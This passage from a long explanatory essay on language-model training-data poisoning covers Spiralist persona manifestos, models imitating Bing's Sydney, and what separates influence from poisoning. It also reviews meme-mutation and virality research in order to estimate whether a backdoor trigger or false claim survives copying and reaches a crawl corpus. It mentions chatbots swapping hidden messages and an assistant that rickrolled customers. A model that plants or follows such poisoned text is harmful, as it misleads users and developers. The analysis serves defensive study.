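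Papadopoulos and colleagues compare these texts with Lopez's personas but do not settle the cause. Llama 3.3 came out in December 2024, too early to have learned from the posts, so its behaviour is consistent with newer models having learned from them. But it is a single model, and it differs from the others in many ways besides age. The Llama 2 passage also suggests that models could write like this long before the posts existed.

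A better precedent is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious in early 2023 for its emotional exchanges with users. Microsoft changed the chatbot within weeks, but transcripts and commentary remained in newspapers and on blogs and social networks. According to Milička and Bednářová (2026), in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, this material entered the training data of later models, which can now imitate Sydney. The researchers used a single sentence to tell 12 models that they were Sydney, and asked them for fables about animals. One fable by Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated nearly identical phrases, which the researchers recognised as a habit of Sydney's.

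Milička and Bednářová built their collection of 4,536 texts for other researchers to analyse, so they did not measure how closely the imitations matched the original or test how the models had learned them. The collection includes texts from versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whose main training data predates Sydney, which would allow a rough comparison with later models. Sydney had advantages that Spiral Personas lack, including a single memorable name and worldwide press coverage. A model that can play Sydney when told to has not necessarily become more like Sydney in ordinary use.

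Some users hope that each generation of models will pass Spiralism on more strongly to the next. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested a simplified version of this process. They gave a model a persona or belief, trained a second model on its output, trained a third on the second's output, and so on. The trait mostly did not grow ("idempotent" means having no further effect when repeated). Developers who train on web text mix any such output with far more other writing, which should make growth even less likely.

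The pseudonymous critic proposed training two models that differ only in whether their data includes Spiralist text from after April 2025, then asking both neutral questions about the gap between one chat and the next. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The training data of models trained in 2026 very probably includes some Spiralist discussion. The critic claims this of every model released after April 2025, but developers stop collecting data months before a release. Much of the discussion in the training data may be Lopez's post and the press coverage, which describe the personas from outside.

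### Writing openly for models

Some established writers also openly hope to influence future models. In *You Should Write More Online*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that people who don't publish are erasing their facts, values and goals from future models. Gwern would pay to have Gwern.net included in training data, and uploads carefully documented code to make models more useful to Gwern. Gwern suggests that writers ask themselves, "is this useful for an LLM to learn?"

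*Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, a 2025 article in The American Scholar, describes people who tailor their writing for AI, including Gwern and the economist Tyler Cowen. Scott Alexander (2025) responded in *Writing For The AIs* that such writers may want to teach models what they know, persuade models of what they believe, or describe themselves in enough detail for a future AI to simulate them. The idea left him "muddled and occasionally creeped out". The software engineer Sean Goedecke writes partly so that models will pass his ideas on to human readers, but agrees with Alexander that trying to shape a future AI's personality is pointless.

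The evidence that any of this works is anecdotal. Alexander reports that ChatGPT sometimes refers him to his own blog posts, but it could be finding them through retrieval rather than recalling them from training. Gwern passes on a claim that current models sometimes adopt a mentor persona called "Gwern", which would be harder to explain without training.

### What separates influence from poisoning

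Poisoning has to mean more than planting text to change how a model behaves, since that definition would include Gwern's essays. Intent excludes accidents such as the glue comment on Reddit and the Sydney transcripts, but it doesn't distinguish Gwern from the Spiralists, because both intend to change models.

Concealment distinguishes the cases better, if one considers the text as well as the campaign behind it. Poison Fountain announces its aims to the press, but its faulty code looks ordinary, whereas a Spiralist manifesto is recognizable as one. Lopez reports that users did try out hidden messages between chatbots, but that text meant for training was usually in plain language. Even if every post is open about its purpose, a few people whose chatbots write hundreds of posts can make a belief look far more common than it is.

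Harm matters most to the people who use the resulting model. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations with chatbots left people with outlandish beliefs, and a model that learned Spiralism from its training data might cause more such cases. But harm is hard to judge in advance, and the people who post manifestos think they are preventing it. Many of them also campaign for AI rights, which Lopez considers legitimate advocacy.

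The developer's consent can't settle whether a text is poison either. Developers collect most web pages without asking the authors, who posted them without asking developers. If a text were poison whenever a developer would have refused it, a company could call any criticism of its products poison.

The most useful test for poisoning is whether the author's plan depends on the developer not understanding what the text is or where it came from. Gwern's plan does not, since a developer who read the essay would probably still want it. Most manifestos, however odd, are also attempts at influence rather than poison. A seed would be poison if it were disguised as ordinary writing so that a later model would adopt the persona unprompted.

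Lopez recommends that developers leave manifestos out of training, which they can do without deciding what to call them. Lopez would also remove all discussion of consciousness, so that anything a model said about its own awareness would be less likely to be imitation. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* objects that such a model would have no words for whatever it had to report.

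## How copied texts change as people pass them on

Spiralist users had their chatbots write new text for each post, but most jokes, appeals and warnings spread when people copy each other's words. How often copying introduces changes matters for poisoning, because a backdoor may depend on one exact phrase, while a false claim can survive in many wordings. The best measurements come from Facebook posts and chain letters that circulated long before ChatGPT. None of this research involved training language models, so the results describe only what happens to a text before a crawler finds it.

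### Tracing copies on Facebook

Adamic, Lento and colleagues (2014), in *Information Evolution in Social Networks*, followed 4,087 large memes posted on Facebook between April 2009 and October 2011. Their data covered more than 460 million posts. Facebook did not yet have a share button for these status updates, so people had to paste or retype a friend's update to repeat it, and could edit it first. The team searched for English updates with phrases such as "copy and paste" or "repost", and grouped them by shared four-word sequences. They counted a group as a large meme if at least one version had 100 copies. The sample therefore leaves out most jokes that spread without a request to repost them.

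To work out whom a poster had copied, the researchers looked at the poster's friends who had posted the same meme earlier. They picked the friend whose text was closest in edit distance, the number of characters one must add or delete to turn one text into the other. For example, changing "thinks that" to "agrees that" means deleting five letters and adding five, a distance of 10. If two friends' texts were equally close, the more recent one counted as the source. A post counted as an exact copy if it was identical to a friend's earlier post, and as a mutation if it matched none of them. The mutation rate, written μ, is the share of copies that introduce a change.

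This method can err in both directions. Choosing the friend whose version is most similar tends to understate change, because the poster may have copied a different friend and altered more of the text. But someone who pasted a stranger's version word for word would count as having changed the text if no friend had posted that version. The figures are most reliable for memes that spread mainly between friends.

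One of the memes came from the American argument over health insurance in 2009. It began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care", added that nobody should go broke from getting sick, and asked readers who agreed to make it their status for the rest of the day. Its mutation rate was 0.11, so 89% of copies were exact. People copied one early version more than 470,000 times. The next most popular version, with 60,000 copies, put "thinks that" at the front so that the sentence continued from the user's name. Some people changed "the rest of the day" to "the next 24 hours", and those who copied from them tended to keep the new wording.

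Gizmodo reported 121,605 versions in 1.14 million posts, or 10.7 versions for every 100 posts. A mutation rate of 11% would produce about that many if nearly every change created a new version. The most popular version accounted for roughly 41% of the posts.

### A few common versions and many rare ones

Adamic and colleagues explain this uneven pattern with the Yule process, a model that the statistician Udny Yule published in 1925 to explain why a few biological genera contain many species and most contain few. The process starts with a single post. All versions are equally appealing, so every existing post is equally likely to be copied in a given period. Each copy has probability μ of containing a change, which starts a new version with a single post. A version with 1,000 posts gains copies about 1,000 times as fast as a version with one, so later versions rarely catch up with early ones.

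Let r = μ / (1 − μ), the ratio of changed copies to exact ones. After a long time, the probability that a version has at least y copies is

P(Y ≥ y) = (1 + r) × Γ(1 + r) × Γ(y) / Γ(y + 1 + r)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. (The paper prints the first factor as r, which must be a slip, because every version has at least one copy and the formula has to give 1 when y is 1.) When changes are extremely rare, r is close to zero and the formula reduces to 1/y. Half of all versions then have two or more copies, one in 100 has at least 100, and one in a million has at least a million. At the health-care meme's rate of 11%, r is about 0.12. The formula then gives 53% of versions only one copy, and about 6 versions in 1,000 at least 100 copies.

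The Facebook memes fitted the model well. At low mutation rates, the model predicts a power law with an exponent near 2, meaning that versions with ten times as many copies are about a hundred times rarer. Of the 123 memes with more than 100,000 versions, 121 followed a power law, and their average exponent was 2.01. Many other processes also produce power laws, so the researchers used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally copies were spread among versions. It is 0 if all versions are equally common and 1 if there is only one version. At low mutation rates, the model predicts a value of (1 − μ) / (1 + μ), or about 0.80 for the health-care meme.

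Across 876 memes that spread almost entirely between friends, the correlation between mutation rate and inequality in the number of copies of each version was −0.97. Some of this correlation is to be expected, since frequent changes leave fewer identical copies. The model failed for a handful of memes that were games. In one, people were asked to add their place of birth, so nearly everyone changed the text, but many users came from the same big cities and produced identical versions by coincidence.

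Mutation rates stayed steady over time, and people altered popular versions as readily as rare ones, so the memes did not settle on a best wording. At a steady rate, if each copy has an 89% chance of being exact, a text has about a 79% chance of surviving two successive copies unchanged, a 31% chance of surviving ten, and a 10% chance of surviving twenty. The researchers removed punctuation and capital letters before grouping the texts, so the measured mutation rate probably misses small changes that would matter to a payload that needs an exact string of characters.

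These odds apply to a single chain of copies. An early version can remain the most common, as it did in the health-care meme, because many people copy posts only a few steps from the original.

### Where the changes fall

A mutation rate includes changes anywhere in a text, but a change to the greeting may not affect the payload. To find out where people edited memes, Adamic and colleagues divided the most popular version of each meme into overlapping four-word sequences and checked how many of the other versions contained each sequence. On average, a sequence from the middle survived in 70.2% of other versions, the first in 59.3% and the last in 50.3%. People who select text with a mouse can easily miss the beginning or the end, and after pasting they tend to add words at either end. The ends also contain more unnecessary words, such as "everyone" or "takes a second".

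These are percentages of versions, not posts. A version that one person posted counts as much as one with 60,000 copies, so a passage in half of the versions may appear in far more than half of the posts.

Some versions were also copied more than the Yule process would predict because of their content. Within a meme, versions with the words "please post this as" had on average 2.59 times as many copies as those without them, although nearly all versions asked readers to repost in some way. Versions with the challenge that most readers "won't" repost but a worthy few "will" averaged 10.98 copies, compared with 7.05 overall. In 102 of the 144 memes where this challenge appeared, the person who introduced it had used it in another meme or had a friend who had. People were copying a successful line from one text to another, much as bacteria pass useful genes to unrelated bacteria.

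Versions in which people had accidentally copied the labels of Facebook's own buttons were only a quarter as popular as versions without them. This suggests that readers are less willing to pass on a text with a pointless or puzzling passage, which is how a payload might look to someone who doesn't know its purpose. These findings don't prove that a particular phrase caused people to repost, since somebody who added a good closing line may also have improved the rest of the text.

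Readers' beliefs also affected which versions they passed on. For the health-care meme, the researchers averaged the political views users gave in their profiles, on a scale from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative). Only about 18% of active American users stated a political affiliation, so the averages describe a minority of the people who posted.

| What "no one should" have to do, in each version | Average politics of those who posted it |
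|---|---|
| Die because they cannot afford health care | −0.87 |
| Be frozen in carbonite because they couldn't pay Jabba the Hutt | −0.37 |
| Be without a beer because they cannot afford one | 0.22 |
| Die because the government is involved with health care | 0.88 |
| Go broke because the government taxes and spends | 0.97 |

Conservatives kept the opening words and reversed the argument. This would have been a failure for anyone hoping to spread the original claim, even though the meme was reaching new people. The jokes relied on readers having seen the original. Of the 61,979 users who posted a version that was not about health care, 93% had a friend who had already posted one about health care.

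Changes can also affect whether a text spreads widely. *The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (Eletreby, Zhuang and colleagues, 2019) used simulations to show that standard models, which assume that a message never changes, can be fairly accurate about the size of a large outbreak but wrong about how likely one is.

### Chain letters on paper and by email

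The Facebook figures come from one website and one kind of post. Chain letters provide an independent check, because people copied them in other ways and researchers analysed them by other methods. In *Chain Letters & Evolutionary Histories* (2003), Bennett, Li and Ma studied 33 versions of a paper letter, collected between 1980 and 1995, that promised good luck to those who passed it on and threatened those who did not. The letters had 15 different titles and gave 25 different names for the original author. Most were faded photocopies of typed pages. They inferred that people photocopied a letter until it was nearly illegible, and then somebody retyped it and introduced a batch of new errors.

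To build a family tree of the letters, they used a file-compression program to measure how similar each pair was. Such a program stores repeated passages only once, so two letters with a lot of text in common take up less space compressed together than separately. The parts that kept the chain going did not change. The misfortunes of people who broke the chain varied more, and unfamiliar names varied most, probably because a typist cannot tell from the meaning that a strange name is wrong. Carlo Dadditt, for instance, also appeared as Carl, Charles, Craduit and Babbit.

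Some changes came in pairs. In the older letters, a General Welch "lost his life" and something happened "before his death". In later ones, Gene Welch "lost his wife" and the other phrase became "before her death". Someone made the second change to keep the story coherent after "life" became "wife". One letter combined details from two branches of the tree, which suggests that its writer had two versions.

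*Phylogenetics of chain letters?* (2019), a post on a blog about evolutionary networks, objects that similarity is not the same as descent. Two letters may resemble each other only because both kept old passages that others lost. The blogger plotted the same similarities as a network, which did not look much like a tree, though a few clear groups remained. This is a good reason to doubt the exact family tree. There is less reason to doubt the finding about which parts changed, because anyone can see that by comparing the letters.

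Email let people forward a letter without retyping it. *Tracing information flow on a global scale using Internet chain-letter data* (Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg, 2008) reconstructs the route of an email petition against the Iraq war that asked each recipient to add a name and send it on. The reconstruction uses the overlapping lists of names in 637 copies from public mailing-list archives. In the resulting tree of 18,119 people, the typical signer was 288 steps from the start. People had reordered names, duplicated or dropped blocks of them, and replaced some with politicians' names. But removing only 483 of the 19,784 links between names was enough to produce a consistent tree, so most people evidently left the existing list alone.

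If people had changed the petition's text as often as they changed the health-care meme, it would have had practically no chance of surviving 288 successive copies intact. For it to have an even chance, no more than about one copy in 400 could contain a change. People may well forward text that accurately, but Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg studied the lists of names and did not measure changes to the petition itself.

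### Claims that outlast their wording

A claim can survive a change of wording because many different sentences can express it. *Rumor Cascades* (Friggeri, Adamic and colleagues, 2014) followed a clear example for several years, a Facebook meme called "money bags". According to the meme, the current month had five Fridays, five Saturdays and five Sundays, this happened only once every 823 years, and passing the message on would bring money. In fact, about one month a year fits the description. People kept changing the month, and in 2010 and 2011 the versions that named a correct month spread the most. They kept the false 823-year claim. A reader can check the month on a calendar, but few would work out how often the pattern recurs, and without the 823-year claim there is little reason to share the message.

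Even text in quotation marks changes. *Memes Online* (Simmons, Adamic and Adar, 2011) examined quotations that blogs and news sites had published in 2008 and 2009. In a speech in August 2008, Barack Obama said that John McCain would not even "follow" Osama bin Laden to the cave where he lived. Somebody reporting the speech live apparently wrote "go" instead, and other writers copied the mistake until 84% of all mentions had the wrong wording. An attacker who relied on the word "follow" would have lost it from most copies almost at once, though those copies still contained Obama's criticism of McCain.

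A copied text can also keep much of its wording while its meaning changes. Simmons and colleagues describe a tweet about a "street style shooting" at Oxford Circus in London, meaning a fashion shoot for a clothes retailer and a soft drink. Three minutes later somebody asked whether there was a "shooting in progress", and within minutes people were warning each other to stay safe.

Longer texts can also lose their original emphasis. *Lost in Propagation?* (Tan, Friggeri and Adamic, 2016) compared 85 press releases and speeches with the news articles about them, the Facebook posts that shared those articles, and the comments on those posts. The language moved further from the source at each stage. When Obama spoke about two hostages who had died in an American counterterrorism operation, he avoided the word "killed". News articles used the word and mentioned drones, and "war" and "drone" dominated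 the comments. Commenters were reacting to the news rather than trying to repeat it, so only part of this drift is comparable to copying errors.

A parody can spread a claim while undermining it. In 2011 a false warning that Facebook would start charging its users appeared in 12.7 million posts. Plain corrections appeared in only about 5,000 posts, but the three most popular parodies appeared in a combined 8.6 million. One gave the starting date as September 31 and told users to avoid the fee by dancing the Macarena naked on the dining table. The parodies repeated the claim about charges, but few human readers would have believed it.

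### Sharing with one click

A share button leaves little room for change because it copies the post exactly. People can add a comment above the post but can't alter the original. *Do Diffusion Protocols Govern Cascade Growth?* (Cheng, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018) examines 98 very large Facebook cascades from 2014 to 2016. By then, the most common kind of large cascade on the site consisted of people resharing photos, videos or links. In the sample, people who reshared took 22.5 seconds on average to do so, compared with about 12 hours for challenges that required people to make something and nominate friends, such as the Ice Bucket Challenge.

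Exact copying also preserves mistakes. In July 2013 people shared a photograph of the money-bags text more than a million times, although that month did not have the five Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays the text claimed. Friggeri and colleagues suggest that the wrong version may have spread more widely than other versions because the photo was hard to edit, though they say this may have been a coincidence.

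One-click sharing preserves a payload's wording but may give developers far fewer separate texts to collect than copying and pasting does. A share often just points to the original post, so a crawler may find only one page even if the post has been shared a million times. Words in a photograph enter a text corpus only if a person or a program transcribes them.

### Exact phrases and loose ideas

A backdoor needs its trigger and the intended behaviour to appear together, so a copy that loses either is useless. At a mutation rate of 11%, most long chains of copies would change somewhere, though not always in the trigger or the behaviour. An invented or unusual word survives pasting but is especially likely to change when somebody retypes the text, as with Carlo Dadditt's name.

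These losses offer limited protection, because the number of intact copies can matter more than their share. The simple backdoor described earlier took 250 documents, and people made 470,000 copies of one version of the health-care meme. If a text became that popular with its payload in the most-copied version, even a high mutation rate would leave many exact copies, although developers often remove repeated text before training. The designer faces a greater risk early on, because if one of the first people to share the text cuts the payload, the shortened version may become the most copied.

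A false claim can survive less exact copying. People can retell the limerick about Lower Wobbleton in prose, translate it or forget how it rhymed, and each version may still contain the claim that the church clock runs on custard. An idea can be lost when its meaning changes, as when conservatives reversed the health-care meme. Changing one word, such as custard to gravy, can destroy the payload, while rewriting the whole limerick as a news story may keep it intact.

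## How far memes travel and how long they last

The changes a text undergoes in copying matter only if people copy it, and most posts spread little or not at all. Experiments and data from social networks suggest that nobody can reliably make a text popular, although its popularity is easier to predict once people have started to share it. It is easier for a text to stay available than to become popular. People may tire of a meme within a week, but pages that contain it can stay online for years, and crawlers collect pages whether or not anyone still reads them.

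### The same songs in eight separate worlds

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, used a website called Music Lab to simulate rerunning history and see whether the same songs would become hits each time. The 14,341 visitors, mostly from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors, chosen at random, saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the rest among eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in each world.

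The first group couldn't see what others had chosen, so their choices showed how much people liked each song on their own. Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in that group, with popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less popular. Different songs also did well in different worlds. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

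The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, the site arranged the songs at random in a grid. The second time, visitors who could see the download counts saw the songs ranked by popularity, which made other people's choices harder to ignore. Success was more unequal and less predictable in the second run. Small early leads grow when people copy each other's choices, just as an early version of a Facebook meme tends to stay ahead of later ones. Since luck decides many of these leads, even someone who knew exactly how much people liked each song couldn't have predicted which songs would become the most popular.

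Downloading a song differs from passing on a joke, and visitors to Music Lab couldn't discuss the songs with each other. But Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real life, which also has critics and advertising. If so, real hits should be even harder to predict.

An attacker might use bots to make a poisoned text look popular before many people have shared it. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, the researchers inverted the songs' popularity ranking. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, though the very best songs eventually recovered. Bots could therefore help a poisoned text spread among people, but they probably can't keep a dull one popular for long.

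### Broadcasts and chains of sharing

Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, measured how rare hits were on Twitter. They tracked links to 622 million videos, pictures, news stories and petitions posted between July 2011 and June 2012. They grouped the posts into cascades, each consisting of one post and all the reposts that descend from it. A new cascade began when someone posted a link that nobody they followed had posted before. The roughly one billion cascades averaged 1.3 posts each. Only one in 4,000 reached 100 posts, and about one in 100,000 reached 1,000.

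At those odds, someone who started 100 cascades would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing at least one reach 100 posts, and would need nearly 2,800 attempts for an even chance. This calculation treats every attempt as typical and independent. The minority of people online who are celebrities or gifted comic writers would do better.

People often say that something "went viral" when they only mean that it became popular. If an account with ten million followers posts a video, the video can become popular without anyone passing it on further. To distinguish such broadcasts from person-to-person spread, Goel and colleagues defined the structural virality of a cascade as the average number of steps between two people in it:

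ν = Σ d(i, j) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of people, d(i, j) is the number of steps between people i and j, and the sum covers every ordered pair. Suppose 100 people repost a joke directly from one account. Any two of them are two steps apart, through the original poster, and the average distance among all 101 people is 1.98. If the same 101 people instead pass the joke along in a single line, the average is 34.

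The cascades with at least 100 posts included nearly every mixture of broadcasting and person-to-person sharing, but the size of the largest broadcast seemed to matter most. Even among pictures and videos with at least 10,000 reposts, the median structural virality was below 3. Petitions scored between 7 and 8, about the score expected if people had passed them on through three or four generations. The researchers suspected that petitions had fewer large accounts to promote them.

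A designer with a small audience usually needs someone with a large one to spread the text, and that person may ignore it or cut the payload. If a large account does post it intact, most readers will see a version that has been copied only once or twice, so it will have had little chance to change.

Researchers often have to infer who copied whom. Goel and colleagues estimated that they had identified the right source in about 95% of cases. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) uses data from Twitter and Bluesky to show that reconstructing the paths can change which users appear influential. This is a good reason to distrust lists of influential accounts, but it doesn't affect the finding that large cascades are rare.

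### What the first few shares reveal

A cascade becomes easier to predict once it has begun. In *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014) studied 150,572 photos uploaded to Facebook in June 2013 and reshared at least five times. They used a statistical model to predict, after a photo's first five reshares, whether it would reach ten. About half of the photos did, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

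| Information the model used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Everything below | 79.5% |
| How quickly people saw and reshared the photo | 78.0% |
| Who reshared it | 73.0% |
| How the resharers were connected | 67.1% |
| Who first posted it | 63.7% |
| The photo and its caption | 55.8% |

Content may matter more than its low figure suggests, because the software recognised features such as food, water, overlaid text and positive words but couldn't tell whether a photo was funny. The figure also concerns growth from five reshares to ten, which is far smaller than a craze. Predictions improved as the researchers observed more of a cascade, but the first few reshares were less useful for telling a large cascade from a very large one. Accuracy was above 80% for photos from the pages of companies, celebrities and other public figures, and slightly under 70% for photos from ordinary users,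 who are more likely to spread a joke.

Cheng and colleagues then compared 983 groups of identical photos uploaded by different accounts, to hold the content constant. Usually one or a few uploads in a group got most of the reshares and the others got very few. Given ten uploads of the same photo and some of their early reshares, the model picked the one that was reshared most about half the time, compared with 10% for a random guess. How quickly the early reshares came was again the best predictor.

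The same joke can therefore fail several times before it takes off, so an early failure is poor evidence that it is harmless. A platform can watch for posts that have started to spread quickly and review them while there is still time, without having to predict which ones will take off.

### What people like to share

Some kinds of text are more likely to spread. In a 2025 review, *The Psychology of Virality*, Rathje and Van Bavel found that most studies linked sharing to intense negative emotions, such as outrage and hostility towards another group. Positive posts sometimes did better, mainly outside politics. For example, readers were more likely to share positive *New York Times* articles. The reviewers knew of no study in which calm, pleasant material spread best.

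People also share things to impress others, to fit in with a group or to show which side they are on. The London steakhouse prank, for example, let locals share a joke on tourists. The story of the rabid vice president combined a political target with surprise and disgust. These features may help explain why people joined in, but many forgotten jokes had them too.

Rathje and Van Bavel point out that such studies usually look for features associated with more sharing and don't try to forecast the rare post that millions of people see. They also warn that widely shared material is often not widely liked, partly because a few people do much of the sharing. By one estimate, about 0.1% of Twitter users shared about 80% of the misinformation there. The spread of poisoned text by people may likewise depend on a few very active users, whose taste could matter more than the average reader's.

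Novelty also seems to help stories spread. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) covers about 126,000 cascades of fact-checked stories that around three million people tweeted between 2006 and 2017. Users were 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one, after the researchers allowed for differences between the accounts that first posted them. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000.

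Vosoughi and colleagues measured novelty by comparing the topics of each rumour with those of tweets that users had seen in the previous 60 days. False rumours were less like what users had already seen, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. The researchers did not claim that novelty caused the retweets. *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021) adds that true and false news probably spread in much the same way, and that the main difference is how likely each person is to pass a story on.

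The sample contained only stories that fact-checkers had chosen, and those stories may be unusual. To check this, the team asked three students to investigate 13,240 other cascades and found nearly the same pattern. The results cover only news and rumours on one network, and a joke that nobody takes for news may spread differently.

### People, bots and false news

Vosoughi and colleagues used software to identify bots and removed them before the main analysis. When they put the bots back in, false news still spread farther and faster than true news. The bots sped up both by about the same amount, so people's choices must explain most of the difference. A second bot detector gave the same result.

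The MIT News article *On Twitter, false news travels faster than true stories* goes further than the evidence when it describes people as "primarily responsible" for the spread of misleading information. The study it covers explains why false stories spread more than true ones, but it doesn't show what share of all false posts came from bots. A botnet that boosts true and false stories equally still increases the spread of false ones. The data also end in 2017, before bots could use language models to write fluent and varied posts.

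More recent bots may be less likely than people to share false news. *MOSAIC* (2025) describes a simulated social network in which AI agents decided what to share. They engaged more with factual news than with misinformation, even without fact-checking. The researchers suspected that post-training had made the models less likely to pass on doubtful claims. This suggests that AI agents that choose what to share would spread false content less effectively than people who find it funny, though a simple bot would still repost whatever its operator chose.

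### Memes and posts written by AI

AI can also write material for people to spread. *One Does Not Simply Meme Alone* (Wu, Weber and Müller, 2025) compared captions for popular meme images written by people working alone, people with help from GPT-4o, and GPT-4o alone. Other participants rated 150 memes of each kind. On average, memes made by GPT-4o alone scored highest for humour, creativity and how likely the raters were to share them. Among the top-rated memes, people working alone had made the funniest, and people working with AI had made the most creative and shareable.

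Because so few posts become hits, the best memes in a batch may matter more than the average one. The experiment doesn't show which memes would have spread, since the raters only said what they would share. The AI also benefited from image formats that people had already made popular.

Figures from real posts suggest at most a small advantage for AI writing. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, used a detector to score 995,629 LinkedIn posts from 0 to 1 for signs of AI writing. Among posts by the same author, a score 0.1 higher went with 1.5% more reactions and comments. Differences in features such as length and links accounted for about 92% of this association. AI-assisted posts were longer and had fewer links, and both went with more engagement. The study did not count reposts, and professional advice on LinkedIn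 is very different from a joke on Reddit.

According to *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025), AI-generated misinformation on X was more likely to go viral than other misinformation, although it tended to come from smaller accounts. It was also more entertaining and less believable. People evidently share some false posts because they are fun, whether or not they believe them.

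AI probably helps a would-be designer most by reducing the effort each attempt takes. On LinkedIn, authors whose use of AI rose posted about 11% more often in the second half of the study period, while those whose use barely changed posted about 6% less often. If each post has a tiny chance of success, making more posts may help more than polishing one.

### How long people stay interested

Subjects hold public attention for less time than they used to. Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, found that hashtags stayed in Twitter's top 50 for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. They saw similar trends in books, films and web searches, but not in scientific papers or on Wikipedia. They argue that people exhaust each subject sooner because they produce and consume more material while their total attention stays limited.

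In Twitter data from *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors*, the average cascade lasted about 150 hours for a false rumour and 72 hours for a true one. Even the six days for a false rumour is much shorter than the months developers take to prepare a new model.

But many memes come back. In *Do Cascades Recur?*, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2016) took the most-shared images uploaded to Facebook in March 2014 and kept those with text. They used software to find near-identical copies, about 1,400 per meme on average, and counted the daily reshares of all the copies throughout 2014. They considered a meme to have come back if its daily reshares had at least two clear peaks and fell by more than half in between.

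By this measure, 59% of the image memes came back, typically about a month after the first burst. Some of these memes were already circulating before 2014. Of those that began that year, 40% came back. New uploads were an important reason memes returned, since only 18% of the most popular individual copies had a second burst. Moderately popular memes returned more often than the biggest hits, probably because most people who might have shared the biggest hits had already seen them.

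Cheng and colleagues could predict fairly well whether a meme would return, but could hardly predict when. Someone designing a poisoned meme therefore can't count on it returning while a developer is collecting data. The figures describe only images that had been very popular at least once, so they are no guide to the far larger number of memes that never caught on.

### Three memes that have lasted more than ten years

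The Navy Seal copypasta is a rant by someone who claims to be an elite American commando with more than 300 confirmed kills and training in "gorilla warfare". It circulated on message boards from about 2010, and people still paste it and rewrite it in other voices, such as a pirate's. The message board 4chan automatically deletes old discussions, but independent archives keep many of them. Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of memes, also preserves the rant and some of its parodies. A crawler can find the text on these sites even when nobody is posting it.

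Rickrolling has lasted just as well but leaves much less text. Since 2007, people have tricked each other into clicking on links to the video of Rick Astley's 1987 song "Never Gonna Give You Up". The video passed a billion views on YouTube in 2021. Pranksters usually post only a web address with a misleading description, so most of the pranks add no copies of the lyrics, which were already on other websites.

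A false claim can return with new details. In 2012 Facebook users began pasting a legal-sounding notice that was supposed to stop the company from using their photos and posts. It had no legal effect, but it kept coming back. In September 2024 hundreds of thousands of Instagram users shared a version called "Goodbye Meta AI", which refused permission to train AI on their posts. Meta, which owns both networks, said the message was not a valid objection. As with the rabies story, journalists who debunked the notice also put copies of it on news sites.

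These memes show that the number of people who share a meme can be very different from the number of pages that contain its words. But these memes are famous because they lasted, so they can't show how long a typical meme survives.

### Deleted pages in old crawls

Web pages often disappear, a process known as link rot. *When Online Content Disappears* (Pew Research Center, 2024) found that 38% of a sample of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. In a separate sample, nearly one in five tweets was no longer publicly visible within a few months. In 60% of those cases, the whole account was private, suspended or deleted. Since platforms try to suspend bots, posts by real people may last longer than posts by bots, but Pew did not compare the two.

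A page that has disappeared from the web may still exist in an archive. Pew took its sample of web pages from Common Crawl, so every missing page in that sample was online when Common Crawl's crawler visited. Deleting a page later doesn't remove the copy in the earlier crawl. The FineWeb dataset draws on Common Crawl collections that go back to 2013. A joke that was online for a week in 2014 could therefore be in the training data of a model built today, if it passed the developer's filters.

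A brief craze can matter if a crawler arrives in time. Suppose a crawler visits a page once every 30 days and a post stays up for three. The crawler has about a 10% chance of catching it. But a craze produces many copies on different sites, which the crawler visits on different days, and some of those copies stay up much longer than three days. The crawler then has a good chance of collecting at least a few, even if the craze is over by the time it arrives.

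Lindy's AI assistant appears to have learned an old meme from its training data. In 2024 a customer asked for a video tutorial, and the assistant replied with a link to the video for Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up". Lindy's founder, Flo Crivello, told TechCrunch that the model had probably predicted what usually follows an offer of a video. If so, the assistant did not retrieve the link from an outside source. Nobody had to plant the link in the training data, because people had been posting it as a joke for 17 years. Lindy solved the problem by telling the assistant not to rickroll customers, which left the model's weights unchanged.

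## How a posted text gets into a training corpus

Most pages that a crawler collects never reach a model. Developers convert the pages to plain text, discard most of them and sometimes have another model rewrite what remains. Any single post is therefore unlikely to get through, but Rickrolling was on so many pages that models were almost certain to be trained on some of them. The best available estimate is that posting the same text in several thousand comments on ordinary websites would leave a few hundred copies in a corpus.

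### From web page to training text

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes these steps in unusual detail. The developers started with 252.6 billion documents that Common Crawl had collected up to the end of 2024. A program extracted the text from each page's code. Simple rules then removed spam and adult sites, along with documents that were very short, very long, too repetitive, too full of symbols or not in English. This left 38.8 billion documents. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, which the developers sorted by topic and scored for quality.

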